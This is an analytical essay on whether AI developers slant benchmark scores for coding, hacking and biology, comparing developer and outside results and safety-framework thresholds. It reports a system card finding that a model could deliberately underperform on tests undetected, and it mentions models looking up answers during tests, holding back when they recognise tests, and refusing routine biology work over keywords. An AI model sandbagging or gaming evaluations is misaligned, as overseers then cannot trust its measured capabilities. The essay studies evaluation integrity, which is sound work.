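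Benchmark data support the idea that refusing is separate from ability. Ren and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks correlated only weakly with general capability (between −0.28 and −0.43), while hazardous knowledge correlated very strongly with it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 questions in eight safety benchmarks and found that strictness in refusing was a separate dimension. However, these benchmarks test how models behave, not whether they can make weapons.

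However, in the same data, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, reports significant refusal rates on routine research tasks. The refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the biology, so a model could refuse a harmless task that contained a suspicious keyword and miss a hazard hidden in a protein file. A developer that lowers its biology danger scores through refusals may therefore lower its scientific scores too. This effect is probably smaller for software, where ordinary bug reports seldom contain alarming words.

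Even a single benchmark can mix safety with general reasoning. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests and harmless ones that check whether a model refuses too much. The research institute Ai2 found that the harmful requests were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with general reasoning, so an average across both is hard to interpret.

Careful testers also test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with the Astra models. A threshold is about what the model could do in the wrong hands. Determined attackers look for jailbreaks, and anyone who stole the model's internal parameters could train the refusals away. Testing without refusals also restores some of the overlap, because the danger score again depends on the model's ability and readers can compare it with the coding and science scores.

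A developer could instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge. The WMDP test was designed partly to help researchers develop methods for this, known as unlearning. If unlearning worked and nobody could easily reverse it, a model could genuinely score very well on general tests and poorly on tests of dangerous knowledge. Readers who relied on the overlap would then wrongly suspect a developer that had removed the knowledge.

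### Fixing equivalences in advance

Testers could also agree beforehand on what a general score implies about danger, so that the comparison no longer depends on readers noticing a mismatch. A reader called Shivam proposed this in a comment under Stein-Perlman's post. Shivam suspects that all AI companies try to beat the capability benchmarks and fail the risk benchmarks, and suggests declaring the two equivalent. Everyone should then treat a model that beats a certain capability benchmark as able to help with a chemical, biological or radiological attack, especially as no developer can guarantee that its model is immune to jailbreaks.

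Part of this method already exists. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark in its capabilities index that shows the expected score for a model at each level of general capability. Someone could draw such a curve for a test of dangerous capabilities, use it to estimate a new model's score, and ask the developer to explain the difference if it reported a much lower score.

In the small model above, a binding equivalence works like a very large *g*. Both slants approach (*a* − *b*)/2*k*, which is 1 for the developer that mostly wants sales. So the proposal would stop a developer from overstating one score while understating the other, but it wouldn't make the scores accurate, because the developer would still slant the single number towards whichever use mattered more.

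The biology evidence raises another problem, because an equivalence based on LAB-Bench would have given every leading model the same rating by 2025, regardless of its skill at virology. A very cautious regulator might accept that and treat them all as dangerous, but distinguishing between them would require the difficult, risk-specific tests that the equivalence was supposed to replace.

Developers can also game a fixed list of benchmarks. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between a test-setter, who wants models to be good at everything that matters to society, and a developer, who wants a high score. The setter knows about only some of the tasks that matter. It announces how it will score models, the developer then chooses what model to build, and the setter publishes the score.

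They prove that if the setter uses a fixed, published set of tasks that leaves some out, the setter can't guarantee the best result for society. There are always possible circumstances in which the developer does better by specialising in the published tasks. This holds even if no test question leaks into the training data, because the developer can train on the type of task without seeing the questions.

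The argument is about a developer that wants high scores, but it should also apply to one that wants low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Such a developer could make its model refuse or unlearn the listed dangerous tasks without changing how it handles similar ones. Under an equivalence rule, it could keep the model's scores down on the listed capability benchmarks and advertise its scores on others.

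Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the test private and choosing its tasks at random. A developer that doesn't know which tasks will come up has to prepare for all the ones it thinks might. If its guesses match what matters in the real world, its best strategy is also the best one for society. But a score from one random task is very noisy. Using more tasks reduces the noise, but the developer then learns more from each round of testing about what the test setter tends to ask.

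Truong and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the resulting loss to society. If there are 1,000 possible tasks and the setter reveals ten in each round, that limit reaches about 9% of its maximum after ten rounds and 50% after a hundred. The setter can keep the limit from rising only by continually adding kinds of task that it didn't know about before. For danger tests, that means paying virologists and security experts to keep writing new ones.

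## Whether developers' published scores differ from those of outside testers

The three views predict different gaps between a developer's scores and an outside tester's. If developers want low danger scores, the outside tester should get lower scores for coding but higher ones for hacking and biology. If developers want high danger scores, the outside tester should get lower scores for hacking as well as coding. If overlapping tests constrain developers, the gaps should be small, or at least run in the same direction for coding as for hacking and biology.

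Outside testers have made this comparison carefully for one well-known science test. For dangerous skills the evidence is much patchier.

### Seven developers on GPQA

Epoch AI took the best model from each of eight developers that it had tested itself on GPQA Diamond, the hardest set of GPQA science questions, and compared the developer's published score with its own. It divided each gap by the standard error of its own score, which measures how much that score would vary by chance, to get a value called z. If the developer's score were unbiased, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 less than 5% of the time.

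| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
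| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |

The table leaves out the eighth model, Mistral Large, because Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score for it. Epoch instead used a figure from another evaluator that the company had endorsed, and that figure can't show whether Mistral overstates its own results.

No developer's score differed significantly from Epoch's (the largest z was 1), but six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch found. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, at least six would favour the developers about 6% of the time. A test that also uses the size of the gaps gives weaker evidence of a difference. Across all seven, the average gap was 1.1 points in the developers' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 3.1.

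Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. That is fair for overstatements of five or ten points, but seven models are too few to rule out a bias of two. The number of models needed is roughly

*n* = (2.8 × standard error ÷ bias)²,

where 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding the bias at the usual 5% level of significance. With a standard error of 2.7 points and a bias of 2 points, *n* is about 14. This treats the developer's score as exact. If the developer's own runs are as noisy as Epoch's, the variance of each gap doubles and the study needs about 29 models.

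A two-point bias would matter to customers. Epoch's own scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were only 0.3 points apart, so an exaggeration much smaller than two points could change which model ranked first.

These sample sizes may be larger than necessary. Epoch usually runs GPQA Diamond 16 times per model, and the average of 16 runs should be steadier than a standard error of 2 or 3 points implies. The standard errors probably also include variation from which questions were chosen for the test. Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so this variation largely cancels out when we compare their scores. A study that compared answers question by question could therefore find a small bias with fewer models.

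The result also depends on which models go into the table. Anthropic reported 65% on the same test for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts. Adding this model as an eighth pair would double the average gap to about 2.3 points and raise z to 2.3, which is significant. That wouldn't be a fair test, since Epoch mentioned this model precisely because the scores disagreed. But with only one model per company, a single addition can change whether the gap is significant.

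Testers can also easily get similar scores on GPQA because it is a multiple-choice test. Epoch AI found that organisations use different prompts and settings for it, but their scores mostly match. Testers have many more choices to make when a model uses tools or a lot of computing power.

### Larger gaps and how they ended

The best-known dispute concerned OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models solved about 2%. Epoch AI, which created the test, published a score of about 10% for the released model on April 18, 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

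OpenAI's December figures included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's, according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. The headline figure came from a version that used much more computing power for each problem, as OpenAI's research chief had mentioned at the announcement. Epoch also used a set of 290 problems, compared with 180 in the earlier set. The model that customers got in April was also different. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, found that the released o3 scored well below the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

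OpenAI's 25% was probably a real result, but it came from a system customers couldn't buy, and OpenAI gave that number the most prominence. In the drug research, trial design and selective publication also made results look better without anyone falsifying data.

The outside tester in this case wasn't entirely independent. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see all the problems and solutions except for 50 held back for checking. Epoch drew criticism for disclosing the funding only after the o3 announcement. It still published a score less than half of OpenAI's, which is some evidence that the funding didn't determine the result.

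Another dispute concerned Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few large companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same site.

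Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good, because the top score is partly luck. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models or versions ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

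Arena, the company that runs the site, disputed much of this. It pointed out that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap, and that the 100-point boost in the researchers' simulation came from a spread of scores they chose. The paper is also inconsistent about the simulation, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena estimates that the boost is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes come in.

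New votes correct for luck, but they don't help if the version on the leaderboard differs from the one released. Meta had entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to please human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer and announced a change to their rules. They also added the standard version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025). The closest thing to an admission in any of these cases came later from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, as he left the company. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

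Developers also choose which scores to publish for their rivals. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that a score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% in about three hours, then rose to 83% by the next day. OpenAI also raised Astra's own score on the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test from 98.6% in a draft to 99.99%. The foundation independently measured 99.9%, so that correction was sound. But a company can also make its model look better by understating a competitor's score, which a check of its own scores won't detect. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models anyone can download), found that 22 had copied at least some of the comparison scores from other reports and only eight included any evaluation by a third party.

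In the cases where a developer's score and an outside tester's clearly disagreed, the developer's was higher. This fits the assumption, common to all three views, that developers want high scores on the skills they sell. But these cases became public because somebody complained, and understated scores don't make the news, so we can't use them to estimate how often developers exaggerate.

### Outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview

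For dangerous skills, Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. When Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026, the company claimed large improvements in finding software flaws and in exploiting them, which means writing an attack that uses a known flaw to do something the software's owner didn't intend.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the UK institute's first results. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems.

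These results supported Anthropic's general claim, with two large qualifications. The practice networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. But the model's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's spending limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might have got further.

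AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

The existence of two versions of Mythos Preview confused the public argument about whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some testers had used the early version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. People who compared those results reasonably concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special, but Anthropic's partners had received the stronger April version. A researcher who compared Anthropic's claims with AISI's first report would have found a gap and might have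 blamed exaggeration, though the two organisations had tested different versions.

Several of the tests were also too easy to be conclusive, because both companies' models scored close to the maximum. Ten attempts is also a small sample. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a difference at least as large as six against three would still occur about 37% of the time.

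Epoch tried to get around this by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval is a real advance, so Epoch judged that the model was clearly a large improvement at exploiting flaws.

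However, this check wasn't fully independent. One of the four tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead was Anthropic's own SCONE-Bench, whose tasks come from Ethereum contracts that attackers had exploited. Epoch took the model's 100% score on it from Anthropic. Other figures in the index came from launch posts and system cards. If developers inflate their hacking scores, Epoch's estimate would include some of that inflation.

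Epoch was much less sure about finding flaws, because no public benchmark could still separate the best models at it. It found that 21 notable organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This is weaker evidence for Anthropic than it looks, because the company was also giving its partners a lot of free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them. AISLE, a startup that sells its own AI security tools, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models were equally good.

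The most sceptical report came from the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Somebody with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 176,000 lines of code and sent them the results, which listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Curl's lead developer wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that his team judged one to be a real flaw of low severity, three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug. (Epoch counted the ordinary bug as a false positive too.) The developer concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing".

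His evidence is good that Mythos Preview found little in curl, but weaker on what that implies. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone. A weak model and a strong one might both find almost nothing in code that clean. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false positives, and the lead developer acknowledged that the model might be much better on other software.

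Overall, outside testers found that Anthropic was right about exploiting flaws, but they couldn't confirm how much its model had improved at finding them. This is some evidence that the company's warnings weren't empty, but it doesn't measure slant in its published results.

### Any success in twelve attempts

Two testers can run the same model on the same tasks and report different scores because they count successes differently. AISI mostly reports average success rates. OpenAI has used a more generous rule for its set of hacking puzzles. It ran each puzzle 16 times and recorded "pass@12", which counts a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Epoch quotes this rule in the appendix to its review.

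If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 20% chance per attempt has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts (1 − 0.8¹²).

| Chance per attempt | Any of 8 | Any of 12 | Any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 46% | 56% |
| 20% | 83% | 93% | 97% |
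| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The effect on a whole benchmark is usually smaller, because some puzzles are much harder than others. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of half the puzzles and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 20%, but its pass@12 score is about 50%. If it always solves a fifth of the puzzles and never solves the others, both scores are 20%. So we can't convert one score into the other without results for individual puzzles. OpenAI also mentions the "best set" of attempts. If that means the best 12 of the 16, one success in any of the 16 is enough, and the 93% becomes 97%.

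The rule raises the danger score, so a company that only wanted low scores wouldn't choose it. OpenAI was even more generous on its simulated networks, where it counts one success in 16 attempts as a pass. AISI reported that the early Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which would easily have been a pass by OpenAI's standard.

There is a good safety reason to count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, because many attackers can retry easily and need to succeed only once. Averages are more informative about a customer's experience, since someone who pays for a model to fix a bug wants it to work the first time. An honest developer could therefore report danger scores under the generous rule and coding scores as averages. A company that wanted publicity for its model's hacking skills might make the same choice, and readers couldn't tell from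 the scores which motive it had.

Developers don't follow one rule consistently, either. OpenAI reported single-attempt averages on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, while Anthropic's SCONE-Bench counts any success in eight attempts. Counting any success in several attempts also hides differences between strong models. A model with a 50% chance of success per attempt is far more useful to an attacker than one with a 20% chance, yet their pass@12 scores would be nearly identical.

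### The missing study

Nobody seems to have published both developers' and outside testers' scores on the same danger tests across many models. Without that data, we can't estimate how biased developers' danger scores are, or tell whether the bias runs in the same direction as in the scores that help market a model.

Even for ordinary benchmarks, developers' scores can rarely be compared with those of outside testers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. The study counted differences in either direction and made no allowance for sampling noise, so it shows that scores often disagree but not that developers' scores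 tend to be higher.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database that can be used to find more pairs of developer and outside scores. It covers more than 22,000 models, records whether the developer or an independent party ran each test, and keeps conflicting scores side by side. In one example from the paper, Meta's old LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the testers had used different software to run it, so a gap of about 15 points can appear even when no tester prefers a particular result.

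A better study would therefore make each comparison twice. In the first round, the developer and the outsider would each test the same checkpoint in their own way, on a coding or science test, a hacking test and a biology test. In the second, they would use the same prompts, tools, computing budget and scoring rule. If the developer's hacking scores were lower than the outsider's in the first round but matched them in the second, the bias would come from the choice of settings, much as it came from study design in the research on inhaled corticosteroids.

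The testers would switch off refusals for the tests of dangerous capabilities and publish the result of every attempt, so that readers could apply their own scoring rules. They would also record how close each model was to one of its developer's thresholds, because a bias that appears only near a threshold could disappear in an average over all the models.

About 30 models would be enough to find a two-point bias if the danger tests were as precise as GPQA, but many aren't. When a model succeeds in three attempts out of ten, the standard error is about 14 points. For the difference between two testers who each ran ten attempts, it is about 20 points. Finding a ten-point bias would then take about 33 models, and finding a two-point bias would take more than 800. Simulated attacks are expensive to run, so the study would also need many shorter tasks, with both testers using the same ones.

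The tests would also have to be hard enough. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) quotes a security company's co-founder, who considered public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. If a developer and an outsider both report 100%, readers can learn little about bias from their agreement. Testers would need to watch for cheating too. A page by NIST, the US standards agency, describes models that looked up answers online during tests, and one tester found that blocking a website with many of the answers lowered scores by about 15%. An outsider with stricter controls would get lower scores than the developer even if both were honest.

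Access is the harder problem, because developers would have to hand over models without safeguards before release, and nobody can safely publish the most dangerous biology questions. Some organisations that could do the work already have access to several companies' models. One is Irregular, a testing laboratory that created CyScenarioBench and works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. In June it told Epoch that the companies' scores on that test were comparable, although Anthropic wrote in a November footnote that each company's score came from different tasks. Irregular's work for the developers is also a reason to have a second outsider repeat some of the tests.

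Governments are in a better position because they can keep the questions secret and don't depend on developers for income. Axios reported that US agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do. If officials ran it on every major model and asked each developer for its own scores on the same tasks, they would have most of the data needed for this study. They could publish the gaps between the scores without revealing the questions.

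## Whether the preference acts on the scores or on the conclusions

Even if every developer's scores matched an outside tester's, a system card could still mislead readers, because the developer also decides what the scores mean. A reader can compare a model's hacking score with its coding score and notice a mismatch. But nobody outside the company can check its judgement that the hacking score is below a threshold unless it has explained where the threshold is. In drug research, authors with company funding were more likely to call a drug safe, even among studies that had found a significant increase in side effects. An AI developer could similarly report accurate scores and draw conclusions that favor its model.

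### Strong scores and findings of safety in 2025

In the 2025 post that discussed Google DeepMind's single-attempt score, Zach Stein-Perlman also checked whether developers' published results on dangerous capabilities supported their conclusions. He thought they mostly didn't, especially in biology and hacking.

| Developer and model | Skill | Published result | Conclusion | What Stein-Perlman found missing |
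|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Biology | Did well on one nearly saturated test and matched or beat experts on three others | Close to the High threshold, but not over it | What result would have put it over |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Biology | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | Didn't consistently help with the key stages of making a weapon | Any comparison with human experts |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4 | Biology | Scores on many tests, with thresholds for a number of them | Below the level that required ASL-3 protections | What most of the thresholds meant and which tests decided the matter |
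| OpenAI, Deep Research | Hacking | 70% on professional-level puzzles | Not dangerous | What score would have been dangerous |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Hacking | Solved one of one easy and one of three medium network puzzles | Not dangerous | The scores on three simulated networks |

For the simulated networks in the last row, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Stein-Perlman inferred that Opus 4 must have done very well.

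A developer's conclusion can be right even if it hasn't stated a criterion for it. Stein-Perlman granted that the hacking scores of Google's model were low enough to suggest safety, although Google hadn't explained what would change its mind. OpenAI's judgement that o3 was close to the High threshold for biology also looks honest in hindsight, since the company treated ChatGPT agent as High that July.

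He also complained about weak elicitation. Anthropic tested two models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built. Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, a difference ten times as large as the one Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic said its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's but, according to Stein-Perlman, didn't explain why. He assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse but acknowledged that there might be a good reason for it.

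Meta's hacking tests were a more extreme case. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thought Meta was right that its model wasn't dangerous, but the low scores hadn't been a good reason for thinking so.

He called these examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little about elicitation for anyone to study it systematically. The examples therefore show that a finding of safety can rest on a badly underestimated score, but not how often this happens.

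### Why developers don't publish exact criteria

Developers can reasonably answer part of this critique by pointing out that doing well on a benchmark is much easier than carrying out a real attack. In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI explained that two of them could find flaws and pieces of exploits but couldn't attack a well-protected target from start to finish without help, so it judged that they weren't Critical. Similarly, in biology, help that improves a written protocol may not get a novice through the laboratory work.

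Some details are also dangerous to publish. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on real software, it withheld the names of the products and how the exploits worked, because some systems might still have the flaws. This is a good reason to keep test questions and exploits secret, but a weaker reason to hide a threshold, because an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a model counts as dangerous if it scores at least 0.60 on a protein test.

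A pass mark can also be risky if the company or its model aims just below it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to do so. A model that had learned the pass mark from its training data would have the information it needed to score just below it.

Developers can also argue that nobody yet knows where to set the thresholds. OpenAI calls its thresholds for Critical biology preliminary and expects to change them. A company that publishes a numerical threshold too early may have to raise it later for honest reasons, and critics will then accuse it of changing the standard to suit its results.

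### Biology thresholds for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published numbers for biology in the Astra card, which addresses much of Stein-Perlman's complaint about o3. Four tests relate to the High level, which concerns helping novices create known threats, and another four relate to the Critical level, which includes helping experts develop new ones.

| Test | Level | Threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
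| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | High | 54% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| Packaging of a gene-therapy virus | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Co-evolution of viruses and bacterial DNA | Critical | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

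The Critical tests use different scales, so each score is comparable only with its own threshold. The High thresholds are based on how well experts did. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three newest Critical tests using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one of them it also used a baseline built from biological data.

Astra passed three of the four High tests and none of the Critical ones, so OpenAI treated it as High. The company could have got a lower result by scoring refusals differently. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63%, which is below the threshold and is the score a company that wanted a low result would have reported. But Astra refused or only partly answered another 16, and OpenAI counted all of these as correct, which raised the score to 90%. Leaving those 16 questions out would give 38 of 44, or 86%,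 which is still above the threshold.

OpenAI also retired two older tests for Critical biology, but this hid no alarming results. Astra scored 0% on the first, against a threshold of 30%, and about 11% on the second, against a threshold of 90%. OpenAI had found that some earlier versions of the model could work out part of the answer to the first test from the name of a setting in the test software.

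OpenAI is also thinking of retiring two High tests because they may be saturated. Astra passed both of them and one of the other two, so the case for High would look weaker without them. OpenAI may still be right to drop them, but it would need to replace them with harder tests of the same skills.

SecureBio, the outside group that wrote the virology questions, also tested a pre-release version of Astra and reported a score of 57.8% after excluding refusals. Excluding refusals from OpenAI's figures gives about 60%. The two scores are close, but SecureBio's test doesn't show whether 31% was the right threshold.

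### The decision that Astra was Critical for hacking

For hacking, OpenAI stated its criterion in words and had to judge whether the evidence met it. Its experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

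Other results were less clear. OpenAI thought Astra's memory of old flaws might have inflated its perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different one and used that. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

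OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. A company that wanted to stay below it could have argued that two targets were not "many", or quoted Irregular's finding about hardened targets.

That doesn't prove that OpenAI was impartial. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI made the announcement while it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Both had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models weren't too risky. "Critical, with strong safeguards" suits both audiences better than "Critical" alone.

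OpenAI was also changing its criteria. In August, when it couldn't yet rule out the Critical level, it disclosed that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, so it probably needed rewriting. OpenAI applied the existing framework to Astra and found that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. It would have been suspicious if the new version had instead raised that threshold to just above Astra.

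### GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2

OpenAI also reached an unwelcome conclusion about its next models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's decision that both were Critical for hacking and High for biology. OpenAI also judged GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6.2 Sol, to be High for AI self-improvement, its first released model at that level. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of these companies, praised OpenAI for admitting this instead of dodging it.

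Two months earlier, OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra below High for self-improvement. On a test of 41 real bugs from the company's own research, Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%). OpenAI wrote that this was below its threshold but didn't give the threshold in its text on that test.

OpenAI seems to rely less directly on the hacking tests than on the biology tests. The GPT-6.2 card lists tests "used to assess" biological capabilities, but for hacking it lists tests "used to inform the assessment". This wording fits the written criterion for hacking, because no single score can show whether a model meets it.

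SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra independently and found mixed changes in its biological skills, with no distinct step up (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). That is consistent with OpenAI's decision to leave the model at High. Mowshowitz also doubted that the model deserved Critical for biology. He wasn't confident, partly because a model that recognises tests might hold back.

Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5.2 are harder to check. Here they are alongside OpenAI's conclusions about GPT-6 Astra.

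| Model and threshold | Criterion | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, High biology | A number for each of four tests | Above three of the four | Treated as High |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical biology | A preliminary number for each of four tests | Above none | Not Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical hacking | Two conditions in words | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Critical |
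| Mythos 5.2, CB-2 biology | No number that outsiders know, according to Mowshowitz | Large time savings, but low marks for feasibility | Not crossed |
| Mythos 5.2, faster AI progress | AI doubles the pace of progress | METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic was about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly 3 | Not met, though uncertain |

The last row shows that a numerical criterion still requires judgement. METR's range includes values above and below two, and speeding up research may not speed up progress by the same factor, so Anthropic could honestly have reached either conclusion.

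In all five cases the developer reached the conclusion itself. OpenAI usually writes "we determined", which leaves unclear whether the testers, a committee or the chief executive made the final decision.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

The frameworks are supposed to settle these questions in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

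They looked for commitments that if a measure of danger reaches a stated level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a stated level too. These commitments should follow from a risk tolerance, meaning how likely and how severe a harm the company will accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. The companies' thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition in either numbers or words.

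Most of the frameworks also left the decision itself vague. Companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and often didn't make clear who could veto a release. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall everywhere without any company breaking its own rule.

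Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and acknowledge that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents. They also compared a very young industry with some old ones. A company that adopted all the best commitments already in use would score 54%, so companies could do considerably better by copying one another. OpenAI's biology thresholds for Astra are more precise than was typical in 2025, but its hacking criterion still depends on words like "many" and "hardened".

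California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### Disagreement inside the companies

A developer is made up of thousands of people who want different things. In the small model of the two slants, a single decision-maker chose both. In a real company, researchers usually run the tests, while executives have more say over what the results mean for a release. If executives care most about a launch and researchers care most about getting the science right, bias is more likely to enter the conclusions than the scores.

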